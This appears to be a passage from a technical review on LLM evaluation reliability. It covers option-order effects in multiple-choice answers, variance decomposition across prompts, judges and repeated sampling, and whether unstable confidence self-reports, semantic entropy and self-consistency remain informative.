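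The result therefore depends on how the evaluator combines the four answers. A majority vote produces a tie, because every option gets one vote. If the evaluator averages the probabilities instead, heat wins clearly. Even without the first order, heat averages 0.40, compared with 0.23 for light and 0.19 each for solar and electrical. Averaging recovers the correct answer here because the preference for position A helps each option only once.

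### Full and cyclic reordering

A full permutation test uses every possible order of the options, which means 24 orders for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic reordering uses only the rotations, as in the radiator example, so ten options need only ten orders. Each option still appears once in every position, which balances out any fixed preference for a position.

However, rotation keeps the options in the same circular sequence. "Light" comes right after "heat" in three of the four orders above, and "solar" never does. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) avoids this by drawing a random Latin square for each question. A Latin square is a set of orders that also puts every option in every position once, but it can vary the sequence. The study reports worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order. Testing only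 some of the orders can make this figure too high, because the model might have answered incorrectly in an untested order.

Ok and colleagues compared the cyclic test, which uses four rotations of the options, with the full test, which uses all 24 orders, on eight open models and four benchmarks. The average flip rate was 37.7 percent under the cyclic test and 47.2 percent under the full test. About one in ten answers that were stable under rotation changed under another balanced set of four orders. The ranking of the results was almost identical under the two tests, with a correlation of 0.997, so rotation is enough to compare models' sensitivity but not to certify that a particular answer is stable.

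To measure these flip rates, the researchers took the letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer, without letting the model write one. *Bits or permutations?* cites earlier evidence that, when written answers and first-token probabilities disagree, the written answers change less with option order. Users of the same models may therefore see lower flip rates.

Ok and colleagues also show why counting a model's As, Bs, Cs and Ds is a poor way to measure how often its answers flip. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of the letter counts (their standard deviation) equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, which is the unevenness of the letters chosen on flipping questions alone. Suppose one model flips on 10 percent of questions and always chooses A on them. Another flips on 40 percent, choosing A on 44 percent of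 those and dividing the rest evenly among B, C and D. Both models choose A about 32.5 percent of the time overall, though the second has four times as many unstable answers.

### Averaging over orders and correcting for preferences

An evaluator can reduce these effects through prior correction or aggregation. In prior correction, the evaluator estimates how much the model favours each option letter and divides the model's probabilities by that estimate. PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' version, makes the estimate from a small set of questions. In aggregation, the evaluator asks the question with the options in several orders and combines the answers. A simple form needs only two orders, one the reverse of the other, and multiplies the two probabilities of each option.

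Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. If a model's preference declines steadily from A to D, each option gains as much in one order as it loses in the other, so the preference cancels across the two orders. A preference for the outer letters, A and D, over the inner ones does not cancel, because reversal only moves an outer option to the other outer position.

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on up to 41 open models. Without correction, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average, depending on which letter held the correct answer. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal method to 8.2. Reversal also lowered the flip rate by about a third and reduced the share of model pairs that swapped rank between option orders from 15.4 to 10.6 percent. PriDe barely changed the flip rate and had no effect on the share of pairs that swapped rank.

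Reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. On about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong option, usually the one it had already chosen most often. If the model tends to choose a wrong answer, averaging makes that answer more consistent. An evaluator who selects a method by its flip rate alone could therefore choose one that mainly makes errors harder to notice.

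### Order effects in current models

Position bias is smaller in most recent large models, and reasoning reduces it further. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the four accuracies. When the models answered directly, with no worked examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step lowered the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The researchers describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune, based mainly on results from DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode.

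The English results do not hold in every language. With step-by-step prompts but no extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese.

Reasoning does not remove order effects from harder comparisons either. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare original machine-learning research designs with versions that contained a flaw. Models often picked the original in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible biases. When Opus chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92 percent of the time, so its correct choices in these cases were rarely lucky guesses. Order also affected the length of the models' reasoning and their stated confidence, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

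Easy questions can hide a position bias. In *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba (2026) tested every option order on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where their accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right in any position. Ok and colleagues found a related pattern within benchmarks, where answers flipped mostly on questions whose top two options had similar probabilities. Near-perfect stability on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of stability on questions where the model is unsure.

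With commercial models, an evaluator also has to check how often answers change when the option order stays the same. Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions, with the options rotated into four different orders, and asked the first version of each question twice.

| Model | Answer changed somewhere in four orders | Same order asked twice, answers differed | Two different orders, answers differed |
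|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8 percent of its answers when the same prompt was repeated, and reordering the options raised this to only 21.0 percent. The first column alone would overstate the effect by suggesting that option order changes a third of Luna's answers. For the other two models, the difference between reordering and repetition was small enough to be due to chance. Many early studies of order sensitivity used open models without random sampling, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. When a model's answers vary between runs, readers can mistake sampling noise for an effect of option order unless the flip rate is compared with the rate for repeated prompts.

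Changing the option order can also affect answers more than repeating the same prompt does. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of political statements. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6 percent of the time, but swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

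The same two studies had almost equal flip rates but different average biases. The model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study, while the bias was only 0.3 points in the second. An evaluator who looked only at the average bias would have concluded that order had almost no effect in the second study, even though it changed about one verdict in twelve. The statements' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.98, so the effect on the final scale was small. Individual reversals had little influence because each score drew on many comparisons.

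Benchmark accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. Suppose that reordering the options on a 1,000-question benchmark turns 60 correct answers into wrong ones and 55 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy falls by only half a point, but 11.5 percent of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Other answers may have switched from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The change in accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on how many answers changed.

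*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) found an extreme case in models designed to choose directly from a list. On tasks with an ordered scale of answers, two random orders of the options produced the same answer for only 58 to 78 percent of items, yet average accuracy changed by less than one point. On tasks with unordered categories, the answers agreed at least 95.6 percent of the time. Accuracy alone would have made the two kinds of task look equally stable. Part of the instability may come from the test itself, because a shuffled scale is unusual; questionnaires more often reverse the order.

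When a question has no correct answer, evaluators cannot use accuracy to detect order effects, so they often count how many times a model chooses each position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomized the order of five possible actions in scenarios about military escalation. Over 29,580 answers, Claude chose position A 22.1 percent of the time, slightly but detectably more than the 20 percent expected if order had no effect. This could happen if about 3 percent of its answers went to A regardless of content and order did not affect the rest. Order could also have affected many more answers and produced the same count, if those answers were spread almost evenly over the five positions. Only repeating each scenario in several orders would reveal such an effect.

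## Studies that compare the sources of variation

An evaluator with a limited budget needs to know which source of variation is largest, and a study that changes only the wording or only the sampling run cannot show this. A few recent studies vary several sources at once and divide the total variance among them. Prompts account for 36 percent of the variance in one study and less than 3 percent in another, largely because the two studies used different kinds of prompts and divided different variances.

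### How different the prompts were

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard creativity test. They used ten prompts and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. A program rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings within each response. They also counted the ideas in each response (fluency).

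For originality, models accounted for 40.9 percent of the variance, prompts for 36.4 percent, the interaction between them for 12.1 percent and repeated sampling for 10.6 percent. For fluency, models accounted for 51.3 percent, repeated sampling for 33.7 percent and prompts for 4.2 percent.

The ten prompts differed in their effect on originality. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, one told it to avoid generic ideas, and one urged it to be bold and weird. Responses to these three had average originality scores between 3.81 and 3.89, compared with 3.49 for the plain request. Adding typos or banning titles and colons changed the average by at most 0.02 points.

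Haase and colleagues call four of their prompts minor variations. If only these and the plain request are counted, the share of variation due to prompts falls from 36 to about 10 percent, according to a rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Even 10 percent is probably too high for pure rewording, because the two variations that raised originality most also asked for "unusual" or "surprising" ideas.

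The 95 percent interval for the 36.4 percent figure is narrow, from 35.8 to 37.1 percent, because the researchers resampled responses but kept the same ten prompts. If those prompts were a random sample from a larger, normally distributed population, the interval would run from about 20 to 65 percent.

Although prompts accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variation in fluency, the "most creative person" prompt cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. The share is small because the models differed even more, from an average of 11 ideas per response for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT-5.2, and because some models varied greatly between samples. With the plain request, GPT-5.1 averaged 216 ideas with a standard deviation of 132.

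Sampling mattered less for originality than for fluency, partly because each originality score was an average over about 48 ideas, which removes much of the random variation, while fluency was a single count.

### Single answers and average scores

Messing uses the term "total evaluation error" for the combined uncertainty from questions, prompts, judges, temperatures and repeated samples. He applies generalizability theory to language models and uses D studies to compare possible designs. One test put 200 MMLU questions to three models, with five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for a total of 72,000 calls.

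Two versions of the paper break down different variances. The version dated April 23, 2026 breaks down the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Differences between questions account for 49.6 percent of it, differences in which questions each model gets right for 20.6 percent, sampling for 19.8 percent, and all the terms involving prompts for 9.6 percent. A revised version leaves out the faulty prompt described earlier and breaks down the variance of the average score. In that version, differences between questions account for 72.2 percent and the prompt terms for 2.7 percent.

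The shares for the average score understate how much single answers change, because gains and losses on different questions largely cancel. In the April version, prompts and sampling together contribute about 0.042 to the variance of a single answer. The chance that two answers differ in correctness is twice that, by the 2p(1 − p) rule for repeated samples, so about 8 percent of a model's answers would switch between right and wrong if it answered every question under two different prompts.

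By contrast, averaging over questions increases the share of error variance from prompt effects that raise or lower accuracy on all questions. These effects make up only 2 percent of the variance of a single answer in the April version. But averaging over 200 questions divides the variance from every other source by 200 and does not reduce these effects, so they would cause about 80 percent of the error variance in a score from one prompt. This agrees with Messing's finding that the usual standard error was 57 percent too small. The faulty prompt probably caused much of that underestimate.

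Messing found a similar reversal with AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judge models decide whether responses are safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses with five versions of their instructions. For a single verdict, the largest source of variation was the interaction between response and judge, at 43.9 percent, because the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. For the average safety rating, the revised version of the paper attributes 43.8 percent of the variation to the choice of judges and only 16.7 percent to the interaction. Disagreements about particular responses largely cancel in an average, but if one judge is more lenient overall, adding responses does not remove the difference.

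The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the average safety rating. Messing did not vary the requests to the models under test, so this figure does not measure how sensitive those models are to wording. A language model wrote the five versions of the instructions as paraphrases, and they may be more alike than prompts from different researchers. Messing therefore treats the estimates for prompts as lower bounds.

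### Prompts that change only some ratings

*Knowledge without Wisdom* includes prompts that differ much more from one another. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The prompts were a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a retrieval-style prompt, a type that adds reference material to the request. These prompts do not belong to one population by Messing's standard of exchangeability.

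Differences between prompts that shifted all ratings equally accounted for about 2 percent of the variance, although this estimate was very uncertain. The interaction between model, prompt and transcript accounted for another 14 percent, so a prompt's effect depended heavily on which model was rating which lesson. All the separately estimated terms that involve prompts add up to about 24 percent. The study had only one rating per cell, so it could not separate the four-way interaction from sampling noise, and together these accounted for a further 24 percent. Including them would raise the prompts' share to as much as 48 percent.

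The study also analyzed squared errors rather than the ratings themselves. Each error was the difference between a model's rating and a measure of how much the students learned, both on a standardized scale. If a new prompt moves a rating from one unit above that measure to one unit below it, the rating changes by two units but the squared error stays the same.

### Why prompts have no single percentage

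The table shows the designs and outcomes behind the shares.

| Study | Objects and facets | Outcome | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models, 10 prompts, 100 samples | Average originality of one response | Models 40.9%, prompts 36.4%, model by prompt 12.1%, sampling 10.6% |
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | The same | Number of ideas in one response | Models 51.3%, sampling 33.7%, model by prompt about 10.8%, prompts 4.2% |
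| Messing, MMLU, April version | 200 questions, 3 models, 5 prompts, 3 temperatures, 8 samples | One right-or-wrong answer | Questions 49.6%, question by model 20.6%, sampling 19.8%, all prompt terms 9.6% |
| Messing, MMLU, revised version | The same, without the faulty prompt | Average accuracy | Questions 72.2%, all prompt terms 2.7% |
| Messing, AILuminate, April version | 141 responses, 3 judges, 5 instructions, 3 temperatures, 8 samples | One safe-or-unsafe verdict | Response by judge 43.9%, sampling 28%, responses 18% |
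| Messing, AILuminate, revised version | Responses, judges and instructions | Average safety rating | Judges 43.8%, response by judge 16.7%, wording under 0.5% |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom* | 16 models, 7 tasks, 3 kinds of prompt, lesson transcripts | Squared error of one rating | Prompts 2%, their estimated interactions about 22%, remainder 24% |

A source's share of the variance also depends on which models a study includes. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest average originality of the 12 models that Haase and colleagues tested. Excluding it roughly halves the variance between models and raises the prompts' share from 36 percent to nearly 50 percent.

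The answer format also matters. Messing had three judges rate the conservatism of political texts on a 1-to-5 scale and, in a separate test, choose between two texts. On the scale, differences between texts in the same category made up 72.4 percent of the variance and sampling made up 9.1 percent. With paired choices, the share from sampling rose to 31.4 percent, the share from the interaction between item and judge to 29.7 percent, and the share from overall differences between judges to 20.7 percent. Messing cautions that the two tests also differed in how they posed the question, so the format may not explain the whole change.

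The statistical scale can change the result even when the answers and prompts stay the same. On AILuminate, where judges found 94 percent of responses safe, the interaction between response and judge accounts for 44 percent of the variance, but 87 percent when the analysis uses log-odds. Some headline figures also leave out most of the variance. Hung's figure of 87.6 percent for preferences, for example, compares only two components, the model's profile across outcomes and how that profile changes with the instrument.

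An evaluator can apply these results to another study only by using the components themselves, and only if the two studies use similar models and prompts. In Messing's simulations, predictions of a noisier model's error based on a low-noise model's components were off by more than 50 percent, but they usually still identified the best way to reduce the error.

### The missing study of self-assessments

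No published study appears to cross wording, option order and repeated sampling on the same self-assessment. The example model's values for stated confidence therefore have no measured equivalents. Nobody knows how much option order contributes to the variation in a confidence score, or whether that contribution depends on the wording.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) has the closest design. It crosses prompts with both presentation orders and repeats each call, but it measures a judge's verdicts on other texts, not a model's descriptions of itself. The study also shows that, for a fixed number of calls, a crossed design covers fewer prompts. With 16 calls and two calls for each combination, an evaluator can test eight prompts in one order, which gives no information about the effect of order, or four prompts in both orders.

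*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tests sources of variation one at a time. It swaps the order of two business models, with 20 samples per order, and then tests whether ratings change when they are requested together instead of separately. Testing them this way can show that each change matters, but not whether option order matters more under some wordings than others.

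Studies of self-assessments cover parts of the design. Xia and colleagues vary the wording and numerical scale of requests for confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats, one of which lets the model pass instead of answering. Hung crosses models, instruments and outcomes, with repeated samples. None of these studies treats option order as a separate facet alongside wording and sampling.

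Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Asking 100 questions in eight wordings and four option orders, with two samples of each combination, would take 6,400 calls per model. Messing's AILuminate study used 50,760 short calls and cost about $12, though models that reason at length would cost much more.

### Spending a fixed number of calls

In the D study of stated confidence, spreading ten calls over several prompts reduced error much more than repeating one prompt ten times. The pattern is similar in real data.

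Messing compared three ways of dividing the same budget, using a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Two strategies used a single prompt, one asking each question three times and the other asking it once. Both stopped improving once they had used all the questions. The third used a D study to choose the numbers of questions, prompts and repetitions. It added questions first and then prompts, and roughly halved the error in estimated accuracy. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the correct value at least 98 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the other two.

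Once the evaluator has used every question, the main remaining error comes from the effects that a prompt has on all questions. Averaging over five prompts divides that error by the square root of five, or about 2.2. This explains the gain even though the prompt effect shared by all questions and models was only 0.5 percent of the variance of a single answer. The result comes from the April version, so the faulty prompt may have made the benefit look larger than it would be with well-made prompts.

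For AILuminate, adding judges was more cost-effective than adding repetitions. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 3 percent. Doubling the number of responses lowered the error variance by 38.7 percent, while relying on a single judge more than doubled it.

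Sampling each question repeatedly helps more when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions than when scoring one model, because the general difficulty of each question cancels out. Based on Messing's April variance components, and ignoring prompt effects shared by all questions, taking four samples per question instead of one would lower the error variance by about 15 percent for one model's score and about 36 percent for the difference between two models' scores.

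Adding more questions does not make a comparison between models reliable if different prompts favour different models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, which estimate a property of a model from its internal activity. In every model family tested, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive with some prompt wordings and negative with others. Much of the variance came from the interaction between model and prompt, which shrinks only when the evaluator averages over more prompts.

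To estimate a model's confidence in one particular answer, an evaluator has to divide the calls to the model among wordings, option orders and repeated samples. The best division depends on how much variation each of these contributes, and researchers have not yet measured all three together.

For a first estimate, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 questions, three prompts and five repetitions, or 450 calls for one model at one temperature. In simulations, three prompts were enough to keep the average bias in the prompt component below 4 percent. A single estimate can still be imprecise, as the wide interval in *Knowledge without Wisdom* shows. When adding prompts and adding repetitions were almost equally useful, the simulated pilots identified the better option only slightly more often than chance.

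Varying the prompt and judge can also show which items need human attention. Messing tested 45 combinations of prompt, judge and temperature on 50 texts about state institutions and compared the verdicts with the majority view of nine people. The models agreed with the majority every time on the third of texts with the most stable verdicts, but only 54.6 percent of the time on the least stable third.

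## Does instability make a self-assessment uninterpretable?

In Messing's test on texts about state institutions, the least stable verdicts were also the ones that agreed least with human judgment, so the instability was itself informative. The strong form of the instability claim leaves no room for this. It holds that nothing follows from an unstable self-assessment, and the argument for it has four steps:

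1. A self-assessment is about something the model has, such as an answer or a belief.
2. If that thing changes with conditions that should not matter, there is no single thing for the self-assessment to be right about.
3. An unreliable score cannot relate strongly to any criterion, meaning anything an evaluator could check it against.
4. An evaluator therefore cannot interpret the self-assessment.

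### What a self-assessment is about

The first premise fits honesty and preferences better than it fits confidence. A lie requires a belief, and a reported preference is mistaken if the model has no such preference. But an evaluator can treat stated confidence as a forecast of how likely an answer is to be correct, and check it against an answer key. Meteorologists likewise check a computer model's rain forecasts against the weather without asking what the computer believes.

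Even for confidence, it matters whether the score describes the question or one particular answer. Suppose a model, asked for the largest moon in the solar system, answers Ganymede with 90 percent confidence in 70 percent of samples and Titan with 40 percent confidence in the rest. Its confidence averages 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A G study with questions as the object of measurement would count all of that variation as sampling error. Yet the confidence varies only with the answer, and it is always higher when the answer is right.

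### How unreliability weakens a correlation

The statistical premise relies on a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Suppose an evaluator has two scores for each question, X and Y, each made up of a true score and an error:

X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T_X, T_Y). They do add to the variance of each score. The reliability of X, written ρ_XX, is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, so the standard deviation of T_X is √ρ_XX times that of X. The same holds for Y. Dividing the covariance by the two observed standard deviations gives

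r_XY = r_T × √(ρ_XX × ρ_YY)

where r_T is the correlation between the true scores. Psychologists call the loss attenuation.

Suppose the example model's stated confidence from a single call has a reliability of 0.42, and an estimate of how often the model answers each question correctly has a reliability of 0.70. If the true correlation between the two is 0.60, the evaluator will observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.42 × 0.70) = 0.33. Spreading ten calls over five wordings and two option orders raises the reliability of the confidence score to 0.79 and the observed correlation to 0.45.

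Suppose an evaluator sends the less confident half of the questions to a human checker. If both scores follow normal distributions, about 61 percent of those questions will also be in the lower half on Y when the correlation is 0.33, 65 percent when it is 0.45, and 70 percent when it is 0.60. A random choice would give 50 percent. One noisy call per question thus gives about half the benefit of error-free scores.

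Under the formula, the observed correlation cannot exceed √ρ_XX, even if the true scores correlate perfectly and the criterion contains no error. This maximum is 0.65 for a reliability of 0.42, 0.32 for a reliability of 0.10 and zero for a reliability of zero. The statistical premise is therefore correct for a score that consists only of noise, but for most scores the observed correlation shrinks gradually as reliability falls. The amount of shrinkage depends on the evaluation's design as much as on the model, since the evaluator can reduce it by using more prompts.

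### When both measures share an error

Spearman's formula fails when the errors in the two scores are related. If they correlate at r_E, the observed correlation gains a second term:

r_XY = r_T × √(ρ_XX × ρ_YY) + r_E × √((1 − ρ_XX) × (1 − ρ_YY))

This can happen when one prompt produces both scores. An evaluator might ask in the same message how confident the model is and how difficult the question is, then reverse the difficulty rating so that high values mean "easy". If the wording makes the model cautious on only some questions, both scores will fall on those questions.

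With reliabilities of 0.42 and 0.70, a true correlation of 0.60 and an error correlation of 0.50, the observed correlation is 0.53, compared with 0.33 if the errors were uncorrelated. An evaluator who then applies the usual correction for unreliability will get 0.98 and conclude that the two measures are almost identical. Shared error can even produce a correlation when the true scores are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.78, the evaluator observes 0.33, the same as in the original example.

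An unreliable score can therefore correlate strongly with another one for a bad reason, and collecting the two scores with separately drawn prompts fixes this. But the correlation can also have a good reason, as in the Ganymede example. When the model names Titan, its answer is wrong and its confidence falls below the average for that question. Both departures count as error in a study of questions, and they are related because the model's confidence changes with its answer. Separate prompts would remove that relationship, so an evaluator who wants to know whether confidence tracks particular answers has to score both from the same call.

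### Variation as a measure of uncertainty

Research on hallucination gives some support to the premise that unstable answers leave a self-assessment with no single thing to be right about. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, interprets incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief.

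But a model without a settled answer can still have a settled probability for each answer. If Ganymede is the answer in 60 percent of samples both today and tomorrow, the distribution is stable even though individual answers vary. A stated confidence of 60 percent in Ganymede would then describe a real property of the model, and the variation in its answers would be the evidence for it.

Several methods use variation in this way. Self-consistency, for example, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) explains that this method assumes many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while errors lead to a variety of wrong ones. The share of samples that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score.

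Free-text answers need an extra step, since two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. They sample several answers to a question. A smaller language model then compares the answers in pairs, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, they add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the groups:

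SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of meaning c. Their example is a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt the model's answers contain. Human checks of 300 answers found the grouping right 92.7 percent of the time on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another.

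Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four models from the OPT family, released in 2022, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten sampled answers from the largest model had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Simply counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

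In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended the tests to newer models and more subjects. They looked for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

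Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A form of self-assessment, in which the model saw its own alternative answers and was asked about its main one, had an AUROC of 0.698, based on the probability the model gave to the word "True". Variation in meaning between answers therefore predicted errors better than the model's own judgment, although the self-assessment appeared to improve with model size.

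The result depends on how finely the method divides meanings. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

In these experiments, the variation that supposedly leaves nothing to be right about predicts whether the model is right, so the second premise is false as a general rule. But the experiments varied only the random draw, not the wording of the prompt. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time under every wording, while another does so 90 percent of the time under one wording and 30 percent under a second. Both average 60 percent. A confidence of 60 percent is accurate for the first model under every wording, but for the second model it is 30 points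 too low under one wording and 30 points too high under the other. Repeated samples from one prompt would not reveal this problem. Variation between wordings can count as uncertainty only if the evaluator wants a probability that holds on average over prompts.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Agreement-based confidence also misses errors that a model repeats. A model that wrongly names Titan in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with consistent errors, such as common misconceptions learned from training data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a formal reason: total uncertainty includes both the spread of answers under a given model and the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one, and semantic entropy measures only the spread.

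*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers is a good signal of confidence, using 50 samples per question and 265,000 in total. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, and it was weakest for the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025. When at least 80 percent of that model's samples agreed on an answer in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Many of these errors recurred under other prompts, and some recurred in other companies' models, which points to shared bias rather than chance. The paper recommends agreement as a rough, cost-saving signal but advises against using it as a threshold for trusting an answer.

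Part of the agreement came from option order. In its summary of the audit, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that shuffling the options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so agreement may become less useful as models reason more.

Small models can do even worse on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a Qwen model's most common answer was correct 52.5 percent of the time on the science problems where its answers agreed most. For a Llama model, the figure was 28.6 percent, lower than on the problems where its answers agreed least.

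In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) drew ten samples per trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the resulting signal, against 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. But the signal is the number of correct samples, which can't be counted without the answer key. If the model repeated one wrong answer ten times, the signal would be 0 out of 10, even though the samples agreed perfectly. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model was right in all ten samples on 48 percent and wrong in all ten on 36 percent. The 0.999 therefore shows that the model's success on a question is highly repeatable, not that agreement between samples identifies correct answers.

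### Fragile beliefs behind perfect agreement

A further objection is that agreement across samples, even on correct answers, can fail to predict whether a model will keep those answers when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the 2025 model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent.

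Xu and colleagues propose testing a belief by asking about its neighbours, which are related facts such as prerequisites and implications. A model that has learned who held an office in a mathematical society should also be able to answer other questions about that person's career correctly. Each fact has about eight neighbours, and their score is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbours. Computing this score requires the correct answers, so it can help researchers study beliefs but cannot replace a confidence score on new questions.

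The neighbour score did predict resistance in the main experiment, which compared facts that the models had answered with perfect or near-perfect consistency. With a single piece of interference from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percent on the 35 percent of facts with the highest neighbour scores and by 28.8 percent on the 35 percent with the lowest. These drops are much smaller than the one in the pilot study, so the figure of 33.8 percent does not measure how fragile consistent answers are in general. Accuracy also depended heavily on the amount and kind of interference. On low-scoring facts, it fell from 97 percent without interference to 62 percent when all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, but much of that loss disappeared when one agent gave the right answer.

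Unlike a paraphrase, the misleading context can also give a model a reason to change its answer. Agreement among several agents is some evidence for an answer, so a model that revises its own may be responding reasonably. The case for fragility is stronger where the context contained only true statements about someone else. A discussion of Leibniz gives no reason to change an answer from Newton to Leibniz, yet this kind of context also lowered accuracy.

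Thirty samples of one prompt all share the same context, so only further tests can show whether the model would give the same answer in a conversation or after reading a document that mentions a rival answer.

### Can there be validity without reliability?

Specialists in educational testing have argued over a similar conclusion since 1994, when Pamela Moss published *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* Moss was concerned with portfolios, which are collections of a student's work. The tasks can differ from student to student, and readers may disagree about a portfolio too often to meet the usual standards for important decisions. According to O'Neill's *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (2024), Moss objected that demanding consistency between independent observations pushes schools towards standardized tasks, which cannot capture some kinds of intellectual work.

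Moss's alternative came from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the context would consider all of a student's work together, debate their disagreements and reach a decision they can support with evidence from the work. *Theory Under Construction* notes that universities already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. It adds that Moss wanted to offer another option, not to overturn reliability.

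Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means a KR-20 coefficient or a correlation between raters, there can be validity without it, because these indices suit only some problems. But validity does require reliability in the broader sense of evidence credible enough for the intended conclusion. Someone who uncritically accepts weak or unrepresentative evidence may reach a true conclusion by luck, but not a valid one. In a later version of the reply, which O'Neill quotes, Mislevy adds that a measure with no reliability in this broader sense would consist entirely of error. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also attributes much of the controversy to inconsistent definitions.

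*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) develops the broader sense. It treats validity and reliability as properties of an argument from observations to a conclusion, and formulas as tools for examining that argument. Reliability then concerns how much one can learn about the student from the observations. O'Neill describes a practical version by Jay Parkes, in which the people who run an assessment decide what would count as repeating it and how much inconsistency they can tolerate before they choose what evidence to collect.

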